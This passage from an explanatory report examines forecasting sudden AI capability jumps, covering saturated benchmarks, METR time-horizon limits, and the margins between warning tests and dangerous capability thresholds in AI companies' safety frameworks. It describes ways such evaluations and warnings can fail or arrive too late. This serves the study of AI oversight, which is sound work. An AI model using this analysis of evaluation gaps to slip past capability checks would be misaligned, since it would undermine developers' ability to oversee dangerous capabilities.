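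The objection also has a limit, because the index would jump if many abilities improved suddenly at the same time. The two largest steps among its recent records, 6.6 and 6.0 points, both came with the first reasoning models, and no later step up to Fable 5 was larger than 3.2 points. The smooth index is therefore evidence that broad jumps have been rare since 2024, but it doesn't show whether individual abilities have jumped.

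### When a test runs out of range

Forecasters can use a benchmark to anticipate a jump only while its scores can still rise or fall. In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 couldn't distinguish between leading models because they all scored near zero. By mid-October the best scores were above 97%. The leading models had intermediate scores for less than three months, which was too short a time to fit a trend and test it on a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, so those tests have little or no room left to show improvement.

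METR also needs much longer tasks to measure time horizons, because most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable and warns that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it completely. A forecaster may therefore have no time horizon estimate for the model that made a jump.

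A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 25 hours by early September if it doubled every 196 days, and to about 62 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Both forecasts are beyond the range METR considers reliable, so its current tasks can't show which was closer.

A test near its ceiling can also make a large gain look small. If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its score rises by less than two percentage points. A forecaster can partly avoid this by tracking the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage, provided that the test has enough questions and few mistakes in its answer key. Otherwise, they need a harder test before scores on the old one reach the ceiling. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* announced in July 2026, may be suitable. It uses a complex board game to test whether models can improve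 through experience, which they still struggled to do at the time. But a new test has no past scores, so a forecaster who switches to one has to rely more on base rates and less on a trend.

### Warning tests and their margins

AI companies have safety frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would require stronger protection. To get advance warning that a model is approaching such a capability, developers can use tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself. The margin between passing the warning test and having the dangerous capability has to be large enough that a model can't cross it between rounds of testing.

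Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave figures for this. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. It aimed for a sixfold margin. In the worst case, a model narrowly passes inspection just before it would have triggered the warning, and the next test comes after nearly four times as much compute. Only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 would then remain before the danger level. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, that is about three months. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

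This margin would fail if a model went from failing the warning test to having the dangerous capability within less than a fourfold increase, because the whole change could happen between two tests. More frequent testing helps, but a single new training method may produce a sudden gain in one release without much extra compute. A better harness can also improve a model's performance. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 this way with no additional training, so a company that tests a model with a basic harness needs a margin for improvements that other people could make later.

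Public scores suggest how far below a danger level a warning would have needed to be set. The record score on Epoch's index rose in 13 steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5. Three of those steps were larger than three points, so a warning set three points below the danger level could have come too late each time. A seven-point margin, about half a year of progress, would have been enough for every step. But a dangerous capability is likely to resemble a single benchmark more than the whole index, and single benchmarks can jump further. On RoboDojo, a warning at 40% would have given no notice of a danger level at 60%, because Fable 5.2 passed both in one release.

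OpenAI says Astra is "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and meets Critical, its framework's threshold for the most dangerous capabilities. In August, about four weeks before the release, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule this out. The warning gave the company time to restrict access, but it was based on a model that already existed, not on a prediction made before training that the next model would reach the threshold.

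A margin is also hard to judge without a stated threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's safety report for its November models. He complains that the company collects many measurements and then decides informally whether a model has crossed a line. In one biological test, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report in that test scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but asks what number would have been above it. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate whether another increase as large as the one from 8.4 to 15 days would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point and isn't convinced that the tests would catch it in advance.

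Tests can take too long to give useful warning. CSET notes that researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run one trial of whether language models help people to plan biological attacks, which would be too slow with a margin of three months. CSET also points out that a test can show that a capability is present but generally can't show that it is absent, because someone may later find a better way to bring it out.

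Faster research would shorten every margin measured in months. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in a November 2026 assessment that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If progress in capabilities sped up by the same factor, a six-month margin would shrink to about three months, or two at the higher estimate. Recent trends probably already include some of that acceleration, so dividing by the full factor may shorten the margin too much. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and considered the risk of further acceleration significant. But the estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't check how much to shorten their margins.
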